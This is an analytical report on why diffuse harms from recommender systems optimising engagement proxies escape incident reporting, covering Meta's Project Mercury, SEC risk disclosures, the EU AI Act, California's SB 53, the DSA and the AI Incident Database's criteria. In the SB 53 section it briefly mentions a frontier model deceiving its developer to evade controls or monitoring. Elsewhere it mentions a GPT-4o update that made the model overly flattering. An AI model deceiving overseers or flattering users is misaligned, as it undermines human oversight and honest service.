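Internal research can also count against a company in court. In the case that led to the District Court's order, 29 US states accuse Meta of misleading the public about the safety of Facebook and Instagram. Meta argued that the people who made the statements could not have known they were false, because social media addiction is not an established condition. It also argued that the court could not attribute other employees' beliefs to them. By Meta's count, the laws of 13 states require some kind of knowledge.

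In June 2026 the judge ruled, based partly on Meta's own files, that the evidence was sufficient for a trial. She cited a 2019 email to Zuckerberg with statistics on problematic use, a presentation that described addiction as common on Instagram, and an employee's worry that pursuing more user sessions gave Meta an incentive to make its product more addictive. She did not decide whether the platforms are addictive or whether Meta had deceived anyone.

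The order shows that companies have an incentive not to study compulsive use of their products. Section 230, a US law that protects online services from many claims over what users post, limits the states' unfair design claims to a few features, such as appearance-altering filters and tools for limiting time, and ranking is not one of them. The deception claims depend on the difference between what Meta said in public and what it knew. A company that had never studied compulsive use could make the same reassuring statements and have fewer internal records that contradict them.

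However, ignorance is not a complete defence. The school districts argue that Meta "knew or should have known" of certain harms, and they accuse Snap of wilful blindness. Meta also kept measuring, surveying and interviewing more than 1,000 mental health clinicians in 2022 and asking 30,000 adults and 30,000 teenagers in 12 countries in 2023 about their control over their use.

Meta also began following 4,000 US teenagers through a school year, after "a senior leadership-level legal escalation", as described in an internal document. Someone involved disliked the study's catchy acronym because it would make the work sound more interesting if it leaked. The plaintiffs say Meta never disclosed the results of the 12-country survey or the study of teenagers. So there is better evidence of pressure at Meta against publishing than against measuring.

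### Project Mercury

The most contested example is Project Mercury, a study Meta planned in late 2019. According to the plaintiffs' brief, Meta would ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month and compare them with people who carried on as usual. Its researchers, working with the survey firm Nielsen, would combine questionnaires with activity logs from the two platforms and smartphone usage data. They wanted to measure effects on polarisation, news consumption, well-being and everyday social contact, and considered their design much better than those of outside studies.

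In a pilot study by Meta, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents quoted in the brief. Meta then halted the project on the grounds that the "existing media narrative" about the company had biased what participants said. The National's *Meta buried causal evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025) reported the pilot's results when the filings became public that November.

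Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, questioned whether media coverage could account for the whole effect. One employee wrote that the study did show a causal impact on social comparison. Another worried that if the company withheld bad results and they leaked, it would look like the tobacco companies that had known cigarettes were harmful.

Stone defended the decision after the filings came out, in posts that Legal Reader quotes. He said Meta had designed the study in stages to overcome "expectation effects", which Fast Company explains as the influence of people's beliefs and expectations on what they perceive. He said Meta had used the pilot to see whether this design would work, and had stopped because it did not. He also accused the plaintiffs of relying on "cherry-picked quotes", according to Biometric Update's *Meta shuts down research showing its platforms are bad for mental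 health*.

The objection has some force. Participants know whether they have left Facebook, and those who have read that it makes people miserable may expect to feel better and say that they do. It is also ordinary practice to stop a study when its pilot fails to solve a known problem. The plaintiffs' account of the pilot gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the effects, so an outsider cannot tell how strong the result was.

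But Meta's researchers have helped to publish a study with the same weakness. This large deactivation experiment from the 2020 election recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, and found small emotional benefits from leaving either platform. Eight of the study's 27 co-authors worked for Meta, according to Reason (2025). Its publication is evidence against Meta suppressing every unfavourable result. It also makes expectation effects a weaker reason for keeping Mercury's results private, though not for abandoning the design. Even so, the working paper did not appear until April 2025, more than four years after the election.

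The plaintiffs also accuse Meta of lying to the US Senate in December 2020, when it said it could not determine whether increased use among teenage girls was correlated with signs of depression or anxiety. The pilot result, as they quote it, does not directly contradict that answer, because it concerns people in general and covers only stopping for a week. Meta's 2019 research, in which young people blamed Instagram for some of their anxiety and depression, is closer to the senators' question, although it recorded opinions rather than measured effects.

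Like the other deactivation experiments, even a full, published version of Mercury would not have isolated the effect of the ranking.

### What companies tell investors

US-listed companies must by law disclose material risks, including risks from AI, in their filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and they can face liability for misleading statements. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Under this standard, companies have to disclose a harm to the public only if it creates a financial risk for them.

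Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, examined how often that happens. They collected 9,001 incidents from the AIID, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's AIM, and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. Language models assigned one of 24 risk types to each incident and to passages about AI risk in the filings, and human coders checked samples. The main comparison covers the 1,901 incidents involving a company that had filings both before and after the incident. An incident counted as missed if no such company had disclosed that type of risk beforehand, disclosed it in its next periodic filing, or reported the incident itself.

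| Kind of incident | Matched incidents | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,901 | 50% |
| System failures (errors, lack of robustness, attacks) | 796 | 33% |
| Social system harms (disinformation and surveillance, damage to the information ecosystem, concentration of power) | 169 | 98% |

Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. Disclosure of AI risks has become much more common, and the share of all incidents not covered by these disclosures fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. For social system harms, however, the share was still 96% in the period since 2024. The gap also exists within individual companies. Alphabet, Google's parent, had disclosed the relevant risk type in advance for 66% of its system failures but none of its social system harms.

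One would expect this pattern if companies disclose the failures that cost them money. It is only indirect evidence about proxy optimisation failures, because a social system harm need not involve a badly chosen objective. The closest example in the paper is a set of changes to Google's search algorithms in November 2024 that cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Alphabet disclosed no matching type of risk in its filings. But Allmendinger and colleagues do not report whether Google's own metrics improved, so this may not be a proxy optimisation failure.

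The size of the gap depends on how finely one sorts the risks. When Allmendinger and colleagues used seven broad categories instead of 24 types, the share of social system harms missed fell from 98% to 58%, while the share for system failures stayed at 33%. They prefer the finer types because, under the broad categories, a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers would count as disclosing damage to the whole information ecosystem. But their method is generous to companies in accepting a general sentence about a type of risk as a match.

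The data also leave out companies that do not file with the SEC, such as OpenAI. They show what companies disclosed but not what incidents cost them, so an undisclosed incident may have cost the company nothing, or the company may have left out a real cost. Neither would necessarily break the law. The most important limit is that the study starts from incidents already in public databases. If nobody outside the video company learned of the extra insomnia, it would not be among the 9,001, so the true share of proxy optimisation failures that companies do not disclose could be well above 50%.

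### Metric changes presented as improvements

Companies sometimes abandon a core metric openly. YouTube moved its recommendations from clicks to watch time in 2012, and later added surveys of viewer satisfaction. Each change implied that the previous proxy had missed something, but YouTube presented both as improvements to the product.

Facebook went further in January 2018, when Zuckerberg announced that he expected time spent and some measures of engagement to fall, but the remaining time to be more valuable. He also said passive viewing, which had been growing quickly on Facebook, was not as good for people as interacting with one another. A reader could reasonably conclude that News Feed had been promoting the wrong thing. But he did not identify anyone who had been harmed or estimate the damage, so an editor looking for an incident would have found only a product announcement.

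The announcement also left out part of the motive. Hagey and Horwitz found that Facebook was worried about falling engagement. They describe an internal training video in which an employee gave both an ethical reason for the change and a commercial one, which was that people would probably leave the app if it was bad for them.

That remark contains a serious argument against the need for reports. If users abandon a product that harms them, the company will eventually correct its proxy out of self-interest. Meta has some evidence that harmed users do leave. According to a 2023 Instagram presentation cited in the District Court's order, teenagers who said the app interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete it.

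Self-correction has limits, however. As the TikTok experiments in the previous section showed, people may keep using a platform they would prefer nobody used. People who do not use Facebook may also be affected by nastier politics, but they cannot respond by deleting the app. Even when departures push a company to change, it can fix the metric without telling anyone what effects the old one had. OpenAI was an exception when it publicly explained a 2025 update that had made GPT-4o too flattering.

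### Trade-off or concealment

The innocent explanation for this silence is that the managers responsible are not hiding a failure, because they see a trade-off where critics see a failure. MSI slowed a decline in interaction and made some content more meaningful, but it harmed politics and news. Facebook acted where it thought the harm was too great, first on civic and health information and in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar, and later on political content.

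Meta could also cite research in its favour. When the 2020 election experiments appeared, Clegg wrote that they added to evidence that key features of Meta's platforms do not, on their own, cause harmful polarisation. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research* reports that the academics who ran the studies disagreed with Meta's account. Clegg's reading was more favourable than the results justified, but he may well have believed it.

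The trade-off explanation still has a difficulty, because weighing two things requires some measure of both. Stepanov's memo set a condition for the loss of MSI, but Hagey and Horwitz describe no comparable limit on misinformation or anger beyond which Facebook would have accepted that loss. If a firm measures one side precisely and leaves the other to argument, its decisions will tend to favour the first, even if everyone involved is sincere.

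Concealment is a more plausible explanation for Mercury, where Meta had a result that some of its staff believed and the public did not learn of it for five years. It remains unproven, because the plaintiffs selected the messages, the objection about expectations is reasonable, and the message about tobacco was a warning about how silence would look, which is weaker evidence than an admission of guilt.

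Whether a company conceals a harm or sincerely sees it as a trade-off matters less for the incident record than it does in court. A manager who sincerely sees a trade-off will not file a report, because she sees no failure to describe. If companies had to report only what they themselves judged to be system failures, the harm would therefore go unreported even if everyone at the company were honest.

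## What triggers a legal duty to report

Current AI reporting laws come close to such a rule, because they mostly oblige companies to report events that look like breakdowns or disasters. Separating the conditions that trigger a duty to report shows where a law would miss the insomnia caused by the video app. The law must bind the company and cover the system, an event must have occurred, the harm must be severe enough, and the system must have caused it. The reporting deadline starts to run only when a case meets all these conditions.

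### The EU AI Act's "serious incident"

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, puts the main duty to report on providers, the companies that develop an AI system or sell it under their own name. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents, but only for "high-risk" systems. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that these include safety components in regulated products and systems for biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement and border management.

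Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunction counts as serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that are meant to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report the incident to the national regulator in the country where it happened, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which harms people in several member states.

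The Act never defines "incident" on its own, and DLA Piper (2025) reported that industry broadly criticised many of the terms as undefined or vague. The European Commission, the EU's executive, responded in September 2025 with *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, which describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance. Under the draft, a system malfunctions when one of its functions does not perform as intended, or when the system falls short of the performance stated in the provider's technical documentation. The draft's examples of incidents or malfunctions are misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected system behaviour.

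Someone could detect any of the first three by checking the system against its specification. "Unexpected system behaviour" can be read more broadly, but the video app's ranking behaved as its engineers expected, although they did not expect its effect on people's sleep.

The OECD's definition of a serious AI incident lists almost the same harms as the AI Act, but it covers harm from ordinary use, even without a malfunction. It also counts serious harm to the health of "a person or groups of people", while the AI Act mentions only a person. The Commission writes that it seeks to align with the OECD wherever possible, so the final guidance could narrow the gap, but guidance cannot change the wording of the Act.

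### The video app under Article 73

The reporting duty does not cover the video app, because choosing the next entertainment video is not on the high-risk list. The remaining conditions still matter, because hiring or credit software is on the list and can also have a badly chosen objective. So suppose legislators had added video ranking to the list.

The next obstacle is identifying an event, because the ranking performed as intended, without any unplanned deviation. But the draft's definition of a malfunction may still apply, depending on what the provider wrote in the technical documentation. If the documentation stated that the ranking helps people find videos they are glad to have watched, a fall in satisfaction could count as a failure to uphold the stated performance. If it stated only that the ranking increases watch time, there would be no shortfall. This reading is inferred from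 the draft's wording. If it is right, whether the harm is reportable could depend on whether the company documented the intended outcome or the proxy, and a cautious lawyer would recommend documenting the proxy.

Severity is less of a problem. The draft counts a chronic disease or a serious psychological disease as serious harm to health. It considers a disease serious when it impairs significant life activities, including day-to-day functioning, so clinical insomnia could plausibly qualify.

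The causation requirement is harder to satisfy. Under the draft, an incident or malfunction counts as a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have happened without it. It is also enough if the harm's absence would then have been "reasonably likely respectively more probable".

The draft does not mention relative risk, so this is an inference. If "more probable" means a probability above one half and the test applies to each person's harm separately, the simple calculation from population rates requires a relative risk above 2. The video app, at 1.04, is far below that, and even rofecoxib, at 1.92, would narrowly fail.

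There are other ways to read the passage:

- "Reasonably likely" may set a lower standard than "more probable". The phrase is clumsy enough to support either view.
- "In its concrete form" may cover harm that came sooner than it otherwise would have, such as insomnia that began in February instead of June.
- A regulator could apply the test to the whole group. With 200,000 extra cases, it is practically certain that the ranking harmed somebody, even if nobody can say whom.

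The group reading best fits the rule's purpose, since the first aim listed in the draft is an early warning system that helps authorities identify harmful patterns. But the draft's examples of indirect causation all involve decisions about identifiable people. For example, a system misreads a scan, a doctor relies on the result, and the patient suffers. A provider could therefore plausibly argue that it doesn't have to report a small increase in a common illness.

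Even under the most generous reading, the deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware of the serious incident. The Act also requires a provider to investigate without delay, but only once a serious incident has come to light. A company that never compares how its users sleep would therefore have no known incident to report or, under Article 73, to investigate.

A widespread infringement concerns the "collective interests of individuals", and the draft's examples of these include public health and the functioning of democratic institutions. But it requires an act or omission contrary to EU law, and the Commission reads Article 73 as covering only infringements that are already serious incidents. The concept therefore shortens the deadline for some reports without adding any new ones.

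### When a badly chosen objective discriminates

Proxy optimisation failures are more likely to trigger a duty to report under the fundamental-rights category. Several of the European Commission's examples involve systems that may be working as designed. In one, software that decides where to cut electricity uses a proxy for household income and systematically cuts off low-income areas. In another, a system ranks water pipes for replacement using a variable that correlates with a neighbourhood's ethnicity, which delays access to safe water for disadvantaged groups. In a third, a lending model uses postcodes and rejects applicants from mostly minority neighbourhoods.

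The examples do not require any of these systems to have crashed or lost accuracy. They are therefore hard to reconcile with the same document's description of an incident as an unplanned deviation. If the Commission keeps both passages, providers and regulators will be able to cite whichever suits them.

In these examples, the problem variable is an input that stands in for income, ethnicity or some other characteristic, rather than the quantity the system maximises. But a badly chosen objective can lead to the same breach. An employer might train recruitment software to find applicants who will stay long at the firm, as a proxy for how well they will do the job. If women have tended to leave sooner because the firm treats parents badly, the software will learn to prefer men. Average tenure may rise while the firm turns away its best applicants. Employment is a high-risk use, and the draft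 lists recruitment software that excludes people by gender as an example of a reportable breach.

Cases like this also avoid much of the difficulty with baselines. If the software recommended 20% of the men and 10% of equally qualified women, an investigator could compare the two rates using only the software's output. They would not need a holdout or a survey of people's health, or have to prove that any one woman would have got the job.

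This route is still narrow. The Commission wants reports only of breaches that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale, because it fears receiving many reports that require no action. An objective that harms everyone equally is also not discriminatory. A regulator would find no discrimination if the video app's ranking disturbed the sleep of men and women, rich and poor, at the same rate.

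Article 73 requires providers to report only breaches of fundamental rights when their AI is in a medical device or in one of several sectors with their own reporting laws. Those laws cover other kinds of harm, and the EU's medical device rules count undesirable side-effects as well as malfunctions as incidents.

### When the duty starts

The guidance still appears to be a draft, with no sign of a final version by early November 2026. The European Commission announced it in *AI Act* (2025), a notice that invited comments until 7 November 2025 and gave August 2026 as the date when the reporting rules would start to apply. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* (2025), Latham & Watkins therefore expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission still listed the guidance as under preparation when it proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the AI Act.

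The Omnibus has applied since 27 July 2026. It postponed the obligations for the listed high-risk uses to 2 December 2027 and those for AI safety components in regulated products to 2 August 2028.

It is less clear whether the reporting duty was also postponed. According to the legal summary *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the delay to December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so it may formally have applied since August 2026. But Section 1 determines which systems are high-risk, and until it applies, it is hard to see which systems a provider would have to report on. This suggests that the duty will have little practical effect before December 2027.

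Systems already in use by the new dates may remain exempt for longer. According to Mondaq's description of the Omnibus, the Act will apply to operators of these systems only if they significantly change the design. A firm that installed the hypothetical recruitment software in 2026 and left its design unchanged could stay outside the rules for years while the software's effects accumulated.

### General-purpose models

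Article 55 places a separate duty on providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models, such as those behind the leading chatbots. These providers must track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission.

Article 3(49) defines serious incidents only for AI systems, and a model is one component of a system. Commitment 9 of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can use to demonstrate compliance, sets out the details for models. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days for much the same harms as in Article 73. It also lists a 5-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), which is not in Article 73 and appears to come from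 the Code. After the first report, the company must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The video app does not meet this condition because its ranking model does one job and is not a general-purpose model. But if a developer trained a chatbot to win users' approval, and the underlying model were capable enough, the developer would have to report serious harm to users' health, and act legal's list explicitly includes mental health.

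The timetable still suits events better than trends. A company may group similar incidents into one report if it files by the deadline for the earliest one. That works for a series of similar crashes. But if a chatbot slightly raised the rate of depression among its users, nobody could say which case came first or when the company had resolved the incident.

A company that is unsure whether it must report an incident may report it anyway. Hennis (2026) claims in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that OpenAI has done this under the AI Act, but the claim comes from a consultancy's website and needs confirmation. A company might report for reasons other than the threat of a penalty, but it would first have to recognise that it had something to report.

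### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose models. Sidhu and colleagues set out the four kinds of "critical safety incident" that a developer must report:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
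- The developer loses control of a frontier model, which causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

The developer has 15 days to report to the California Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

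A company that makes only a video app is not a frontier developer, so it does not meet the first condition. The developer of a frontier chatbot that slowly made its users more anxious would meet that condition, but the event probably would not qualify. Nobody stole the model's weights, lost control of it or caught it deceiving its developer, so the event could qualify only under the second category, and only if a gradual rise in anxiety counted as a catastrophe.

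The fourth category does not require any harm to have happened, so California's legislators were evidently willing to make a company report a warning sign. But that sign is a model working against its developer, whereas in a proxy optimisation failure the system increases the quantity its developer told it to increase.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended, uses California's definition, so the outcome is the same. Sidhu and colleagues note that an earlier version instead tied safety incidents to thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. They were high, and the video app would still not have been a frontier model. But the thresholds counted total harm across many people, and a total is easier to apply to diffuse harm than a list of dramatic events is.

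### A law that does not wait for an event

The strictest rules in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online services, apply to very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Whether or not anything has gone wrong, these companies must assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, including risks to users' physical and mental well-being, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. If a company neglects this duty, the European Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

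If at least 45 million of the video app's 50 million users lived in the EU, the company would have to assess what its ranking might do to their health, even if it did not know about the 200,000 cases. The company writes the assessment itself, so the weak point is the assessment's quality. The company could mention sleep in a general paragraph, point to an optional bedtime reminder and never compare people on the old and new rankings.

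During 2026 the Commission challenged several companies on their assessments and their steps to reduce the risks. None of the findings in this table is a final decision.

| Date in 2026 | Service | What the case concerns | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender | Preliminary finding of a breach |
| February | Shein | Points and similar rewards for activity | Formal proceedings opened |
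| 10 July | Instagram and Facebook | The same kinds of feature as in TikTok's February case | Preliminary finding of a breach |
| 6 November | TikTok | "Rabbit holes" in the For You feed | Preliminary finding of a breach |

In the first TikTok case, investigators used TikTok's risk assessments and internal data, a review of scientific research, and interviews with experts on subjects such as behavioural addiction. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok disregarded important indicators of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. The video company in the example could produce these figures from its existing logs. The night-time figures would be especially useful in the version of the example where most of the extra insomnia occurred among people who watch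 after midnight.

A TikTok spokesperson called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and said the company would challenge them by every available means (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). TikTok's owner, ByteDance, had reportedly hoped for as much as $186 billion in revenue in 2025, so the maximum fine could be around $11 billion.

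The investigation into Meta began on 16 May 2024, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces 6% turnover fine* (2026), and took almost 26 months to reach a preliminary finding, which Meta can now contest. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) cites an inadequate assessment of risks to well-being and ineffective safeguards, much the same grounds as in TikTok's case.

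The Commission also wants Meta to make its recommender "less engagement-oriented", as quoted in Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026). The commentary calls the legal basis "contestable" and argues that the decision makes more sense as strategy and symbolism. Its criticism points to a drawback of not requiring a specific event. Isola (2026), in *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA*, observes that "addictive design" still has no precise definition, so a platform may not know in advance which designs are unlawful.

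### The case against viewing time

The November case against TikTok comes closest to an official finding that a company chose the wrong proxy. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes how the feed shows users more of whatever they interact with, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. A teenager who keeps watching videos about weight loss will therefore see more of them, whether she watches out of interest or distress.

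The Commission objects partly to how TikTok's algorithm weighs evidence of what users want. Users can press a "not interested" button, but the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to such explicit choices, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*. Someone may ask for fewer weight-loss videos and still get them because she pauses on each one. The Commission suggests that TikTok rely more on stated preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal and test the algorithm regularly.

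Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports officials as saying that EU regulators had never before directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender, and that they knew of no earlier enforcement action of this kind anywhere. One official said the investigation was "addressing a business model". TikTok's own risk assessments had already identified some of the problems, but the Commission says the company did not analyse them properly or introduce adequate safeguards. Because TikTok had a duty to assess risks, there was a written record of a risk that no reporting law required it to disclose as an incident.

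Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* reports that TikTok told Reuters the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and distorted how the platform works. TikTok also said it gives people "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. It should be possible to settle this part of the dispute by measuring how much a feed changes after someone repeatedly presses "not interested".

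To find against TikTok, the Commission has to show that the company assessed and managed a risk badly. It does not have to count the people whose health got worse or prove that the feed caused any one person's illness. The DSA can therefore apply to a harm like the video app's when the reporting laws cannot. But the case could end with a fine and a redesigned feed without producing a dated event, an identified victim or an estimate of how many people the old feed had harmed.

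## How incident databases decide what counts as an incident

Anyone can submit a published account of a harm to a public database, even if no law requires the company to report that harm. Editors then decide whether the account describes an incident. For the video app, their decision would depend more on who described the harm, and how, than on how much harm the ranking did.

### The AIID's five questions

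Aviation has clear definitions to work from, but people still disagree about what artificial intelligence is. The AI Incident Database (AIID) therefore relies on a set of rules that grows as its editors meet new cases. Atherton and McGregor published the current version on 1 October 2026. Editors ask five questions about a source:

1. Is there a specific event? A single occurrence or a traceable series will do, but a general risk, trend or criticism will not.
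2. Can they identify an AI system, even if they do not know the exact model?
3. Did the system help to cause the harm? In practice, editors ask whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it.
4. Was there harm or credible near harm, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

The threshold for harm is low. An unjustified account suspension can qualify, and so can a near miss, such as a bank employee stopping a customer from sending money to a scammer who has cloned a relative's voice. The system does not have to malfunction. Atherton and McGregor include "a harmful ranking or recommendation" among the ways a system can be implicated, so the rules do not exclude proxy optimisation failures as such.

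Editors also presume that certain material does not belong among the incidents:

- thought experiments, forecasts and speculative scenarios
- general criticism of a product or technology, with no identified harm
- errors that stay inside testing or private drafts
- demonstrations of a security weakness that nobody has exploited
- routine downtime and ordinary inconvenience
- stories in which AI is only a label, a funding goal or the intended use of some data
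- aggregate claims that editors cannot break down into identifiable events, unless the claims themselves describe a bounded episode

Most of these presumptions exclude material in which AI has hurt nobody, but the presumption against aggregate claims may exclude evidence of a great deal of real harm. An editor can set a presumption aside if the source documents a concrete event that passes the other tests. A study of averages rarely documents such an event, so editors usually file it as an issue instead.

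### Where issues and variants came from

The people who assembled the AI Incident Database's first collection searched Google for events and left out any that were hypothetical or academic, or had caused no real harm. The database opened to the public in November 2020. Within two years, its review queue held a backlog of reports that failed the test for an incident but still seemed worth keeping. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed a second category for them, the issue, defined as an alleged harm that "has yet to occur or be detected".

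They took the idea partly from computer security, where a widely used catalogue separates a known weakness in software from an event in which the weakness exposes someone's data. People should be able to fix the weakness before such an event happens. Aviation in the United States also has two tiers. People must report accidents, which involve death, injury or sufficient damage, while reports of lesser incidents are usually voluntary.

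An especially contentious part of the backlog was a group of at least nine reports about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians. The AIID's editors kept them in the database as issues and were waiting for someone to document a misidentification before treating them as an incident. The editors could instead have treated the system's existence as a violation of privacy and other rights. But McGregor and colleagues noted that human guards might impose similar harms without the software, in which case the reports would fail the causal test.

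In a blog post about the proposal, McGregor and colleagues called their definition of an incident "eventy" and gave examples of what it excluded. For example, it excluded research showing that small changes to street signs could fool machine-learning systems, because nobody had yet exploited the weakness. It also excluded an article about deepfakes and online relationships because "we lack a specific example".

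The street signs were excluded because the harm had not happened, and the deepfake article because it did not identify a case, though the harm may well have happened many times. An aggregate study of insomnia has the same problem as the deepfake article. It also fits the definition of an issue badly, because the 200,000 extra cases have already occurred and the study has detected them, though without identifying which people they are.

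The 2022 proposal also introduced variants, which are separate incidents that involve the same system as a known incident and have similar causes and harms. If a checkpoint camera misidentified 50 people, editors would write up one case fully and attach the others as variants. This was mainly to save labour, because every new incident takes time from an editor and then from the people who classify it.

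### The same insomnia, submitted twice

Suppose a university team compares users on the old and new rankings and publishes a study that finds the 200,000 extra cases but includes no individual case histories.

Now suppose a lawsuit reaches the AIID. In it, a teacher claims that she began watching until two in the morning after the ranking changed in March. Her doctor diagnosed insomnia in June, and she lost her job in September.

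The table applies the five questions to both documents.

| Question | The study | Keller's lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Specific event? | No, it reports a difference between two rates | Yes, one person's illness, with dates |
| Identifiable AI system? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the system help to cause the harm? | Yes, for 200,000 unidentified people | Keller alleges that it did |
| Harm? | Yes, insomnia | Yes, insomnia and a lost job |
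| Adequate evidence? | Yes, for the difference in rates | Yes, for what she alleges |
| Likely classification | Issue | Incident |

Editors are supposed to treat such a study as an issue until someone can identify the underlying incidents, which nobody can do from the study's data. An editor who wanted to admit the study could still argue that the launch of the new ranking was the event. For recurring claims about rankings, however, Atherton and McGregor tell editors to look for "a bounded deployment and traceable transactions or decisions". The launch might count as a bounded deployment, but nobody can trace any of the extra cases to a particular recommendation.

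Keller's lawsuit is easier to include because the AIID records public allegations without ruling on whether they are true, and court filings are among its preferred sources. The editor could write that the app "allegedly" contributed to her insomnia.

The weak point is whether the ranking caused Keller's insomnia. On the study's figures alone, the odds are 25 to 1 that she would have had it anyway, so a strict editor who had read the study might conclude that the ranking probably made no difference to her. Her own history could shift those odds, especially if she had slept well until March. But an editor who had seen only the lawsuit would have no particular reason to raise the objection. McGregor and colleagues explain in their blog post that most decisions depend on whether someone alleges that a case meets the stricter criteria. Keller's lawyers would allege this, but the university team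 couldn't because it would have no specific person to point to.

One would expect the reverse if better-supported claims were more likely to become incidents. AIID users can still find the study, because they can search issues and incidents together. But an issue has no incident ID, the record in which editors enter a date, a description and the people harmed. A researcher who downloads only the incidents would find Keller and miss the other cases.

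More lawsuits would not make the AIID's record of the harm accurate. If one in 10,000 of the app's 5.2 million users with insomnia sued, there would be 520 plaintiffs. Assuming that they are typical of those users and that the ranking prevented no cases of insomnia, it would have caused insomnia in only about 20 of them. The AIID could end up with one incident and 519 variants, most of them about people the ranking had not harmed, and still have no incident record for nearly all the people it had harmed.

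### Choosing a date

Every incident needs a date, and Atherton and McGregor give an order of preference:

1. the date of the harmful event
2. the date when harm first occurred in an ongoing episode
3. the earliest identifiable event in a bounded series
4. the date of a lawsuit, complaint, recall or investigation
5. the first public report of harm
6. the publication date of the main source, as a last resort

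An editor can stop at the first line for a car crash. The second line applies to Keller's case, and the date would be June or earlier, depending on when she can document that her insomnia began. The date she sued would matter only if nobody could establish the earlier date.

If an editor did record an incident based on the study, nobody could say when the first extra case occurred. The editor might be able to use the launch date under the third line, if the researchers knew it. Otherwise the editor would use the date of the study's first press coverage or its publication. A harm that began in 2023 and was discovered in 2026 could therefore appear as a 2026 incident, which would hide the delay in discovering it.

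### Why editors want an event

The AIID's rules suggest several practical reasons for requiring an event, one of which is that it gives the database a unit to count. Without an event, the insomnia could be counted as one incident (the ranking change), 200,000 (the extra cases) or some number in between, and any choice would be arbitrary. Atherton and McGregor themselves warn researchers not to treat incident counts as safety rates, however, which makes this reason less important.

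Individual cases are also easier to verify than statistical estimates. An editor with no medical or statistical training can check when Keller filed a lawsuit and which app it names, but cannot easily check an estimate of 200,000 cases. However, this check confirms only that someone made an allegation, and an editor could likewise confirm that a published study reported an estimate. Other researchers could also test the study by repeating it, whereas they could not repeat what happened to Keller that spring.

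Avoiding duplicates seems to me the best reason for incident databases to record specific events rather than trends. When a second newspaper covers a robotaxi that blocked an ambulance, or a regulator later investigates, editors can attach the new source to the existing incident because the sources describe the same event. Editors have no specific event to match when the source is a study of a trend. If one team finds extra insomnia among German users in 2025 and another finds it among under-30s worldwide in 2026, the two groups overlap by some unknown amount, so an editor could not tell whether the second study describes a new harm or more of the old one.

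A database can solve this without requiring an identified victim by creating one record for each combination of system, change and outcome, and attaching every study of that combination to it. The extra insomnia after the March ranking change would have one record, however many researchers measured it. Editors would still need a way to judge weak studies, which would take time they already ration.

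### Where the rules leave room

An event does not have to be short to count as an incident. The AI Incident Database lists the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) discuss the case in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. It is unclear when the harmful parts of the algorithm came into use, and just as hard to say when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care. The paper also describes a tension between creating one record for the whole scandal and a separate one for each family.

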